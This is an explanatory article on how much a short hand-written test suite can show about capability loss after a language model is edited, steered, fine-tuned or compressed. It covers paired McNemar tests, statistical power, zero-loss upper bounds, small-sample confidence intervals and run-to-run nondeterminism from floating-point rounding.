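# Small hand-written test suites and the statistical power to detect capability loss after a model is modified

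## What does a before-and-after capability check measure?

A before-and-after capability check tests whether modifying a trained language model damaged abilities that the change was supposed to leave alone, such as arithmetic or general knowledge. Researchers ask the model the same questions before and after the change and compare the two scores. They can use large public benchmarks, but they often use a short list of questions they wrote themselves, called a probe suite. Each question in the suite is called an item, and a grader marks the model's answer right or wrong.

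Suppose a researcher edits a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so that it names a company's new chief executive instead of the old one. To check for damage, the researcher writes ten questions on other subjects, such as arithmetic, capital cities, translation and coding. The unedited model, or baseline, answers nine correctly, and the edited model answers eight. That difference alone doesn't show that the edit reduced the model's ability.

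### Why a change to a model might do damage

The edit is one example of an intervention, meaning any deliberate change to a trained model or to the way it runs. A weight edit changes a chosen piece of knowledge directly in the weights, which can also shift answers on unrelated subjects that depend on the same weights. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new, usually narrower data, and can overwrite skills that aren't needed for that data. Unlearning trains a model to stop producing some body of knowledge, and related knowledge may be lost too. Pruning deletes weights that seem to contribute little, though some of them may matter for rare tasks. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer digits, which adds small rounding errors to every calculation. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and shifts the model's internal signals in a chosen direction while it runs, which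 can disrupt responses to inputs that didn't need steering.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) illustrates that last failure. One method of steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 16 points. Neutral text fell on the wrong side of the boundary that the method used to recognise dishonesty, so the method steered harmless inputs too.

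Editing a model can destroy its capabilities or barely change them. *ManiEdit* (2026) compares a new way to edit weights with older methods over 500 successive edits to a model with seven billion parameters. With two of the older methods, accuracy on three standard language tasks fell to almost zero after the first 100 edits. With the new method, accuracy stayed within a point or two of the unedited model's throughout, and on one task it went from 83.6% to 82.5%. A ten-question test would immediately reveal a collapse to zero, but it couldn't measure a fall of 1.1 points because its score can only change in steps of ten points.

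Small falls in capability matter to people who design interventions. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested steering on four models and seven behaviours and set limits on how much the steering could reduce capability. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5% of the steered settings passed on both behaviour and capability, compared with 72.7% with a limit of three points, so a difference of two points often decided whether an intervention counted as usable.

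### Why the suites are short

Ten questions take perhaps an hour to write and seconds to run, so a researcher can repeat the check after every adjustment. The researcher can also read every answer, and might notice that the modified model still answers correctly but has started to ramble, which a percentage score would not show. The questions can also target the specific abilities the researcher is worried about. According to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), side-effect checks on steered models usually rely on a small set of hand-picked metrics.

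The habit is common well beyond that field. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical. Of these, 82% said they had judged models with their own prompts or tasks, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Twelve began with informal "vibe checks", which one interviewee called irreplaceable. Another found standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their product. Neither study looked at researchers who edit weights, and the survey probably overstates how common the practice is because its volunteers came from social media. Still, people used their own questions because benchmarks often didn't fit their work, and that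 reason easily extends to those researchers.

Starting with a small test suite is also statistically defensible when changes have large effects. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes beginning with about 20 queries. Early in development, one prompt change might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%, and a few test cases are enough to detect that. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks because early changes have large effects, and adds that more mature systems may need larger suites.

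The argument is sound, but it depends on the effect being large. When a researcher checks an intervention for damage, the effect on the items in the suite should be small or absent if the intervention is well designed. The same guide from Anthropic describes regression evals, which test whether a system still handles what it used to. According to the guide, these should have a pass rate close to 100%, and a decline is a signal that something has broken. A drop from 9/10 to 8/10 is a decline, but how strongly it suggests damage depends on how the score relates to the ability.

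### The score and the ability behind it

The researcher uses the ten questions, such as "What is 17 times 24?", to infer whether the model can still do arithmetic. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes this in the language of psychological testing: the model is the test taker, the questions are test items, and the score is a basis for inferring a separate property, called the construct.

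School examiners face the same problem, because each version of a test is a sample of the content it covers. Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 2 Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement*, a technical report on American school tests, requires that students of equal ability get the same results whichever items they receive.

In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. An estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different selection of questions would have produced a different score. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

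In the running example, the modified model answered eight of the ten questions correctly, compared with nine before the modification. No statistics are needed to conclude that it gave fewer correct answers on this occasion. But a claim that its ability fell extends to questions the researcher didn't ask.

Estimating a model's score on all possible items from its score on ten requires an assumption about how the ten were chosen. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that a test's questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to that paper, describes a question universe and separates a model's underlying skill from luck in which questions were drawn. If the ten items are a random draw, probability theory can describe how far the score on them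 is likely to be from the score on all possible items.

The assumption that test questions are drawn at random is false for a hand-written suite, because the researcher made the questions up. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, acknowledge that test examples may be hand-curated but still model them as independent random draws. Independence is a separate assumption. Five questions about the same paragraph, for example, are not fully independent, and they provide less information than five questions about five different paragraphs. Treating the questions as random draws is still useful because it lets the researcher estimate how much a result could vary by chance with the questions drawn. That estimate does not cover errors from how the researcher chose the questions, which may not represent the ability being tested.

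### The vocabulary of chance

A model's true accuracy is the share of all questions in the population that it would answer correctly. Nobody can observe it, but the scores of 90% and 80% are estimates of it for the baseline and the modified model.

Estimates scatter. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 85% and that the researcher draws many different suites of ten questions. The model will score ten on about 20% of the suites, nine on 35%, eight on 28%, and seven or less on 18%. The standard error measures this scatter: it is the standard deviation of the score across repeated draws, or roughly how far a score typically lands from the true accuracy. For items marked right or wrong, Miller gives the usual estimate as

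√( s(1 − s) / n ),

where s is the observed score and n is the number of items. For nine right out of ten, that is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10), or about 9.5 percentage points. The drop that the researcher saw was ten.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a specific claim that the data might contradict. Here the null hypothesis is that the edit left the model's true accuracy unchanged, and the alternative is that the edit lowered it. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as unfavourable to the modified model as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. A small p-value means that the result would be unusual if the edit were harmless.

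People often misread p-values. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent errors even among researchers and statistics teachers. One of the most common is to treat the p-value as the probability of a hypothesis. If the researcher's test gave a p-value of 0.04, that would not mean there was a 96% chance that the edit did damage. The calculation assumes the edit was harmless, so it can't give the probability that it was. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) adds that a small p-value does not show which assumption failed. The edit may have done harm, or the researcher may have tried several suites and kept the one with the most striking result.

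The significance level is the p-value cut-off that the researcher fixes before seeing any results. Five percent is the convention, though Kübler and colleagues remark that the number has no deeper meaning. The significance level caps the rate of false alarms (type I errors), where the test reports a loss even though the edit was harmless. Someone who treats any fall in the score as damage is also following a decision rule, but nobody has worked out its false-alarm rate.

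The opposite mistake is a missed loss, or type II error, in which the edit lowered the model's true accuracy but the test does not detect it. Power is the probability that a test detects a loss of a stated size when one exists. Ten questions would almost certainly reveal that an edit had wrecked the model completely, so the suite has high power against a collapse. Its power to detect a true fall from 90% to 80% is lower, and its power to detect a one-point fall is lower still. Anthropic explains that with few questions, only a large difference in capability is likely to be statistically significant.

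A confidence interval gives a range instead of a single estimate. If its assumptions hold, a procedure for 95% confidence intervals will, over many repetitions, produce ranges that contain the true value 95% of the time. This does not mean that any one range has a 95% probability of containing the true value. The textbook formula is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the baseline's nine out of ten, this gives 71% to 109%, even though a score cannot exceed 100%. For a score of ten out of ten, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width, which wrongly implies that the model's true accuracy is certain to be 100%.

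Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, trace both absurdities to the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. Even 100 questions were too few in their simulations, where nominal 95% intervals from the textbook formula contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The alternatives they recommend include the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0% and 100%. It gives about 60% to 98% for the baseline and 49% to 94% for the modified model.

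Those ranges overlap heavily, but that does not show whether the edit did harm. Each range is calculated from one score alone, even though both scores came from the same ten questions.

### Four kinds of item

The baseline and the modified model answered the same questions, so neither could have an advantage from getting easier ones. Kübler and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that measures the same patients before and after a treatment, where the two sets of measurements are not independent and an analysis that treats them as independent gets the uncertainty wrong. For a model with an accuracy near 50%, if about a tenth of its items change between right and wrong, they calculate that such an analysis would overstate the uncertainty of the difference by a factor of about 2.2, which would make real losses look like noise.

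The remedy is to compare the results item by item. Every item falls into one of four cells, which Kübler and colleagues label a to d. Suppose that in the running example the modified model got one of the capital cities wrong and that nothing else changed:

| | Modified model right | Modified model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline right** | both right: d = 8 | lost: b = 1 |
| **Baseline wrong** | gained: c = 0 | both wrong: a = 1 |

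A lost item goes from right to wrong, and a gained item goes from wrong to right. Both count as flips. If b items are lost and c are gained out of n, the accuracy drop is (b − c)/n and the flip rate, the share of items that changed in either direction, is (b + c)/n. Here, the drop and the flip rate are both 1/10.

The same two scores could have come from a different table. The modified model might have lost two items and gained the one that the baseline got wrong, so that b = 2, c = 1, d = 7 and a = 0. The gain cancels one of the losses in the totals, so the accuracy drop is still ten points, but the flip rate is 30% instead of 10%. The exact paired test checks whether lost items outnumber gained items by more than chance would explain. It uses only b and c, so a researcher who records only "9/10 before, 8/10 after" can't run it.

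## Why can a loss of one item in ten not show that a model got worse?

In the running example, the edited model missed a capital city that the baseline knew. The edit may have reduced the model's ability, and the model would then also do worse on many questions the researcher never asked. Or the edit may have changed a few answers in each direction with no overall loss, and the ten questions happened to include one of the losses. The exact paired test gives the probability of a result at least this bad if there was no overall loss.

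### Why only flips count

Consider the whole population of questions that the suite stands for. Let P_b be the share of them that the edit turns from right to wrong, P_c the share that it turns from wrong to right, and P_d the share that both models get right. The baseline's true accuracy is P_d + P_b, and the modified model's is P_d + P_c. The true accuracy drop is the difference between them:

(P_d + P_b) − (P_d + P_c) = P_b − P_c.

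Questions that both models answer correctly, or that both get wrong, don't affect the difference in accuracy. The edit lowered the model's accuracy if and only if P_b, the probability that the original model answers a question correctly and the edited model gets it wrong, is larger than P_c, the probability of the reverse.

Suppose the null hypothesis is true and accuracy did not change. Then P_b and P_c are equal, and the probability that a randomly chosen flipped question was a loss is P_b/(P_b + P_c), which is one half. Kübler and colleagues call this ratio the degradation probability, and their test checks whether it is larger than one half. An edit could change a fifth of all answers and still satisfy the null hypothesis, as long as half of the changes were gains.

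Each flip therefore behaves like the toss of a fair coin, with heads for a loss and tails for a gain. If the suite contains m = b + c flips and the items are independent, the number of losses b follows a Binomial(m, 1/2) distribution, which is the distribution of the number of heads in m tosses. The probability of exactly k losses is C(m, k)/2^m, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k flips out of m. The one-sided p-value adds up the probabilities of the observed number of losses and of every larger number:

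p = [ C(m, b) + C(m, b + 1) + … + C(m, m) ] / 2^m.

The statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out in 1947 that only the disagreements matter when comparing two proportions measured on the same cases. His test used a bell curve to approximate the coin-toss probabilities. The exact version uses those probabilities directly, so it needs no approximation when there are only a few flips.

The test ignores the eight questions that both models got right because they contain no information about whether losses outnumber gains. They do affect the estimated size of the loss, since one lost item is ten points in a suite of ten and a tenth of a point in a suite of a thousand. Using a large-sample approximation, Kübler and colleagues show that deleting every unchanged item leaves the power of the test the same, because the measured drop and the noise grow in the same proportion.

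### A net loss of one item

If the modified model loses one item and gains none, only one result has changed. If the modification did not affect the model's ability, that change was as likely to be a gain as a loss, so p = 1/2.

The same scores of nine and eight could also come from two losses and one gain. Three coin tosses have eight equally likely outcomes. Three of these have exactly two heads and one has three, so the chance of at least two heads is p = (3 + 1)/8, which is again 1/2.

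These two results agree because a net loss of one item always gives a p-value of exactly 0.5. When losses exceed gains by one, the number of flips is odd, so losses and gains cannot tie. If each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, losses outnumber gains with probability one half. The p-value equals this probability because a net loss of one is the smallest possible net loss, so every result in which losses outnumber gains is at least as bad.

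That argument does not depend on the length of the suite. If a model goes from 900 correct answers to 899 on a thousand questions, the p-value is 0.5, whether one answer changed between right and wrong or 101 did.

A single lost item is very slight evidence that the edit did damage. If the edit could only do harm, the flip was certain to be a loss, and if the edit had no overall effect, the chance of a loss was one half. A loss is therefore at most twice as likely under damage as under no damage. If a researcher believes from experience that one edit in ten of this kind does damage, the lost item would raise that probability from 10% to 18% at most. Two losses and one gain would be at most about 1.2 times as likely under damage, which would raise the probability from 10% to about 12% at most.

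Treating any fall in the score as a sign of damage can produce many false alarms. Kübler and colleagues give about 10% as a typical flip rate, the share of answers that change between right and wrong, for compressed or sped-up models. Suppose an edit flips 10% of answers, half in each direction, so that true accuracy stays the same. The score on a ten-item suite would then fall 27.5% of the time, rise 27.5% of the time and stay the same 45% of the time. More than a quarter of such harmless edits would look damaging. Answers can also flip like this when nobody has modified the model.

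### How many losses would be enough?

When there are no gains, the p-value is one half multiplied by itself once for each lost item:

| Lost items (no gains) | One-sided p-value | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

At the 5% level, the one-sided test needs at least five lost items and no gains. In the running example, the score would have to fall from nine to four. A two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, doubles the p-value and needs at least six lost items and no gains. The one-sided test is reasonable here because the researcher is only looking for damage, but the researcher has to choose it before seeing the results. Someone who would have reported an improvement if the score had gone up is in effect running a two-sided test.

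The test requires more losses if the modified model also gains items. With one gain, six losses give a p-value of 0.063, so seven are needed. With two gains, nine losses are needed, for a total of eleven changed results, which is more than a ten-item suite can produce.

All this assumes that items flip independently. Five losses on questions about the same paragraph might have a single cause, and the p-value of 0.031 would then be much too small.

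Statisticians disagree about whether the exact test is too strict. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) discusses a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant. The number with over-reactive airways rose from two to eight. Although seven children developed the problem and one lost it, the two-sided exact test gives a p-value of 0.070, which is not significant at the 5% level.

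Fagerland and colleagues calculated false-alarm rates for 9,595 scenarios with between 10 and 100 pairs of observations. At the 5% level, the exact test's false-alarm rate averaged 2.0%, and only 0.9% in the scenarios with 10 to 30 pairs. The rate is so far below 5% because the test's p-values move in large jumps. With no gains, the one-sided p-value drops from 0.063 at four losses to 0.031 at five, with no value in between.

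They prefer the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and the full probability of anything more extreme. For the 21 children, this gives a p-value of 0.039 instead of 0.070. The mid-p test doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 5%, but the rate stayed below 5% in every scenario. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever reporting the exact test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) follows them in recommending the mid-p test for small AI evaluations with right-or-wrong scores. Kübler and colleagues use the exact test and treat strict control of false alarms as necessary.

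The choice matters for borderline results, and a net loss of one item isn't borderline. For a single lost item, the one-sided mid-p value is 0.5 minus half of 0.5, or 0.25. With more flips and the same net loss, it rises towards 0.5. McNemar's original approximation is more lenient. It divides b − c by the square root of b + c and compares the result with a bell curve, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.16 for one lost item. Three lost items would be significant, with a p-value of 0.042, even though a fair coin lands heads three times in a row 12.5% of the time.

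### What a ten-item suite can detect

Suppose that an edit really does damage the model, and that it only ever turns right answers into wrong ones. If the true accuracy drop is 20 points, each item has a 20% chance of being a lost item. The exact test detects the damage when at least five of the ten items are lost. The binomial distribution gives the probability of that for any true drop:

| True accuracy drop | Power of the exact test | Power of the mid-p test | Average drop in the exact test's significant results |
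|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.2% | 1.3% | 51 points |
| 20 points | 3% | 12% | 52 points |
| 30 points | 15% | 35% | 54 points |
| 50 points | 62% | 83% | 60 points |

If the edit in the running example had really lowered the model's accuracy by ten points, only about one suite in 600 would show it. The true drop would have to be about 58 points for the test to have the customary 80% power. The mid-p test has more power because it needs four lost items instead of five, but it still misses nearly nine in ten losses of 20 points.

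Few real edits cause only losses, and gains change the figures somewhat. If the edit also turned 5% of all answers from wrong to right, but the net drop was still 50 points, the exact test's power would be 54% instead of 62%.

Writing better questions would not solve this. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a benchmark can measure the intended ability well and still be too small for the comparison at hand. A cleverer analysis would not help much either, since the paired test already uses the data more efficiently than a comparison of two separate scores. The same paper found that, across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, the paired test was typically about 2.15 times as efficient as a formula for independent samples. At that ratio, ten items in a paired test provide only about as much information as twenty items analyzed as independent samples.

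With ten items, a measured drop must be at least 50 points to be significant, so a significant result will overstate any true drop smaller than that. The last column of the table shows by how much. If the true drop is 20 points, the result will be significant in only 3% of cases, and the measured drop in those cases will average 52 points, or 2.6 times the true drop. If the true drop is ten points, a significant result will overstate it about five times.

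*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) calls this a Type-M (magnitude) error, a term from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin. For comparisons of classifier accuracy, it found that severe exaggeration was likely when the test set was small, the true difference was small or the two models agreed on few items. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) describes the same pattern in medical trials. The exaggeration grows as power falls, and at 13% power a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9 on average.

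*Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* warns that the usual measure of exaggeration can overstate the problem. In one of its examples, at 10% power, the standard ratio is about 3.5, but it would be 1.4 even if researchers reported every result, because the ratio uses the absolute size of each estimate and errors in opposite directions don't cancel. That caution doesn't apply to the table above, which assumes that the edit only loses items. The average drop across all suites therefore equals the true drop, and all of the excess comes from looking only at significant results.

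The exaggeration matters to a researcher who runs short suites on many edits. If one suite gives a significant result, the loss may well be real, but the size of the reported drop is almost useless for judging how serious the loss is.

### When no items are lost

If the edited model had instead kept every correct answer on the ten items, that would also be weak evidence that the edit was safe, though researchers often treat it as a sign of safety.

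Let p now stand for the true loss rate, the share of all questions that the edit turns from right to wrong. The chance that one item shows no loss is 1 − p, so the chance that ten independent items all show no loss is (1 − p)^10. A ten-item suite would therefore show no losses 35% of the time if the true loss rate were 10%, and 5.6% of the time if it were 25%.

The one-sided 95% upper bound is the loss rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

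(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259.

Losing none of ten items is therefore compatible with a true loss rate of up to 26%. In the running example, the baseline got only nine items right, so only nine could be lost, and the bound rises to 28% of the questions the baseline can answer. The edit's gains might offset some of those losses, but we can't tell from the absence of lost items how many gains there are.

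The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. For a hundred items the rule gives 3%, and the exact bound is 2.95%. For ten items it gives 30% instead of 26%, because p is no longer small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, state the rule for samples of more than 30.

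The rule comes from medicine, where doctors often have to interpret a record with no complications. Its exact origin is unclear. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit it to Louis (1981) and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). The 1983 paper's title begins "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the origin as unknown and traces the first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

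Winkler and colleagues repeat one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples. A dye that radiologists inject before a scan causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new dye to 167 patients, and none of them reacts. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new dye's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one, so the result doesn't show that the new dye is as safe as the old.

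A researcher might object that this ignores prior knowledge, since few would believe that a carefully targeted edit could destroy a quarter of a model's abilities, whatever the results on ten questions. Winkler and colleagues agree that prior knowledge should count, and use Bayesian statistics to include it. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing what was known before the data, and updates it with the results. For the new dye, they chose a prior centred on the old dye's risk, and the upper bound fell from 1.8% to 0.11%.

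Most of that reduction comes from the prior, though. Winkler and colleagues also show how much the answer depends on the prior when no events have occurred. For zero events in ten trials, a prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives an upper bound of 23.8%. Other priors that statisticians describe as uninformative give lower bounds, in the extreme case arbitrarily close to zero. A researcher who has measured the effects of many similar edits can reasonably claim a tighter bound than 26%, but should present those earlier measurements as the evidence, because ten items with no losses add little to them. To support the claim that an edit did no important harm, the researcher needs a non-inferiority test with a margin set in advance.

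### Better intervals for short suites

Bowyer and colleagues tested the textbook interval and its alternatives on simulated evaluations, where they knew the true accuracy and could check whether each interval contained it.

They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each suite size (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). This made 80,000 simulated evaluations, and they repeated the process five times. For every evaluation, they calculated intervals by several methods, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy.

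The textbook intervals, which already fell short with 100 items, did worst on the smallest suites. The bootstrap, a popular method, also did badly. It redraws items at random from the researcher's own results thousands of times and uses the spread of the resulting scores as the interval. The redrawn suites can contain only the kinds of results found in the original sample, so if a model gets ten out of ten, every redrawn suite also scores ten out of ten and the interval has no width.

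A model like the baseline, with a true accuracy of 90%, will get a perfect score on 35% of ten-item suites. For a perfect score, the textbook formula gives an interval that contains only 100%, so it misses the true value. It also misses on the rare suites with very low scores, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true value just 65% of the time.

Two kinds of interval performed well at every size. One is the Wilson interval, whose centre for x correct answers out of n is

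(x + z²/2) / (n + z²),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Since z² is about 3.84, this is almost the same as adding two right answers and two wrong ones to the results before working out the score. The interval extends on each side of the centre by

z √( x(n − x)/n + z²/4 ) / (n + z²).

For nine out of ten, the centre is 78.9% and the distance on each side is 19.3 points.

The other is a Bayesian interval. Bowyer and colleagues start with a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After x right answers and n − x wrong ones, the updated distribution is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1), which most statistical software can calculate. For nine right answers out of ten, it is Beta(10, 2), and the interval is its middle 95%.

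| Score | Textbook formula | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 59% to 98% |
| 8/10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% | 48% to 94% |

When a model's true accuracy is 90%, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals each contain that value in 93% of ten-item suites. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is guaranteed to do so in at least 95%, but Bowyer and colleagues find it wider than necessary.

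The simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because the true accuracies came from the uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues checked whether this mattered by also simulating models that were mostly good or mostly bad, while keeping the uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the textbook ones, especially for small suites.

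Bowyer and colleagues also simulated two models answering the same questions. The models' results were usually positively correlated, because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. On small suites, all of the non-Bayesian intervals for the difference between the models contained the true difference far less often than their stated confidence level. The researchers recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing or, more simply, one that treats the two scores separately. They compared only intervals, not the exact paired test, whose limit on false alarms holds for a suite of any length.

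The simpler Bayesian method can also produce a figure that sounds much more alarming than a p-value of 0.5. If the baseline scores nine out of ten and the modified model scores eight, it gives a 71% probability that the baseline's true accuracy is higher. The calculation is correct, but it starts from a 50% probability that the edit did harm and rules out an edit with no effect. It also treats the two accuracies as unrelated, which implies an average difference of 33 points between them before any data are collected. Nobody expects a difference that large from an edit that changes the name of one chief executive. Even with those assumptions, the 95% interval for the change runs from a gain of about 23 points to a loss of about 40.

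### But the model really did get the question wrong

Many researchers run their models at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next word. In principle, such a model is deterministic, so the same question always gets the same answer. The baseline named the capital correctly and the edited model did not, and repeating the test would give the same result, so it seems odd to attribute the difference to chance.

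The objection is right that the edited model fails that question, whatever the p-value. But the coin toss in the exact paired test represents chance in which questions ended up in the suite, not in the model's behaviour. Kübler and colleagues treat the model as a deterministic function throughout their derivation, so all the randomness comes from the choice of questions. They note that the same mathematics can also handle answers that vary from run to run.

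Suppose that a model always gives the same answer to the same question, and that in a population of 1,000 questions, an edit turns 50 answers from right to wrong and another 50 from wrong to right. The model's overall accuracy is unchanged. One researcher writes ten questions that happen to include a lost item and concludes that the edit did damage. Another writes ten that happen to include a gained item and concludes that the edit improved the model. Both are wrong about the model's ability, even though they described their own ten questions correctly. Rerunning the suites would give the same results, so repetition wouldn't reveal the mistake.

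One wrong answer can be a good enough reason to reject an edit. If a company's assistant has to give the correct emergency number and the edited model gets it wrong, the company doesn't need to know whether the model's general knowledge has declined. A suite of such requirements works more like a checklist than a sample.

A lost item is a reason to test the ability further. The researcher could write fifty new questions about capital cities and put them to both models. The new comparison should exclude the original question. The researcher chose the topic because the edited model failed that question, so including it would count the same loss twice.

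## How can answers change when the model has not got worse?

A researcher who puts the same ten questions to an unmodified model twice might get nine right answers the first time and eight the second. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Small differences in a computer's arithmetic can also change an answer, and a grading program can reject a correct answer because of its format. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* names another source of variation, randomness in the environment, which matters for models that use tools, for example. The score also depends on which questions the researcher happened to write.

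### Rounding errors at temperature zero

A model should always give the same answer to the same question at temperature zero, but rounding can change the answer. The computer calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) by adding long lists of numbers and rounding as it goes, so the order of the additions can affect the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

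Researchers disagree about why the order changes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to the parallel parts of a graphics processor (GPU), which can finish their work in a different sequence each time. Thinking Machines quotes that explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. Its researchers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results. They blame changes in batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together. Batch size affects how the software divides up its sums. It depends on how many other people are using the server, so a researcher who tests models through a commercial service can't control it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also reports that a prompt can produce different text when it is run alone than when it is run in a batch.

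Changing the number format can also change a model's answers. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on the same hardware at temperature zero and got different outputs when they switched between two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. They got the outputs to agree more often by redoing the last step of the calculation at higher precision when the top candidates for the next token had similar scores, but this didn't help with batches of eight or more requests.

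A rounding error changes the text only if two tokens are almost equally probable. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The chosen word affects everything the model writes afterwards, so the two answers can become very different.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on twelve setups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, one reasoning model's accuracy in BF16, a 16-bit number format, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the setups, or almost three problems. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points, partly because random changes in individual answers average out over a longer test. Models that don't write out long chains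 of reasoning varied less on AIME'24, by under two points. With 32-bit numbers, the variation on AIME'24 was practically zero for all four models, but 32-bit calculations are slower and need more memory.

### Flips without damage

Kübler and colleagues measured how many flips to expect when nothing important has changed. Their main baseline was Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, running in BF16 on eight H100 GPUs. They gave it 25,282 items from six benchmarks that cover reasoning, science, mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. They then repeated the test four times under conditions that in theory make no difference: with the same command, with different software, on one GPU instead of eight, and on an older type of GPU, the A100.

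Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the items flipped each time. The flips nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy stayed between 42.4% and 42.6%. Kübler and colleagues also tested compressed versions of the model. The table shows some of their results, with p-values from the exact paired test on all the items together. A negative drop means accuracy rose.

| Change to Llama-3.1 8B | Lost items | Gained items | Flip rate | Accuracy drop (points) | p-value |
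|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same command again | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 302 | 305 | 2.4% | −0.01 | 0.56 |
| A100 GPUs | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| FP8 compression | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| KV-FP8 compression | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | 1.73 | below 0.00001 |

In the plain rerun, 328 of the 331 flips came from the mathematics benchmark, where the model has to write out its working. The flip rate there was 6.6%, and four of the other five benchmarks had no flips. A rounding error has more chances to change a word in a long answer, so a suite of one-word questions should be more stable than one of multi-step problems.

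If the items in a ten-item suite flip at a rate of 1.3% to 2.8%, equally often in each direction, the score will fall on about 6% to 12% of reruns even if the model has not been modified. At the flip rate for the mathematics items, it will fall on 22% of reruns.

The two FP8 versions show why the number of flips is a poor measure of damage. FP8 stores the model's weights in 8 bits and does most of the arithmetic in 8 bits. KV-FP8 keeps the original weights but uses 8 bits for the attention calculation and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results about the text so far. Each version flipped about 9% of the items. FP8 gained slightly more items than it lost, so there is no sign of damage, but KV-FP8 lost 199 more than it gained, far more than chance would explain.

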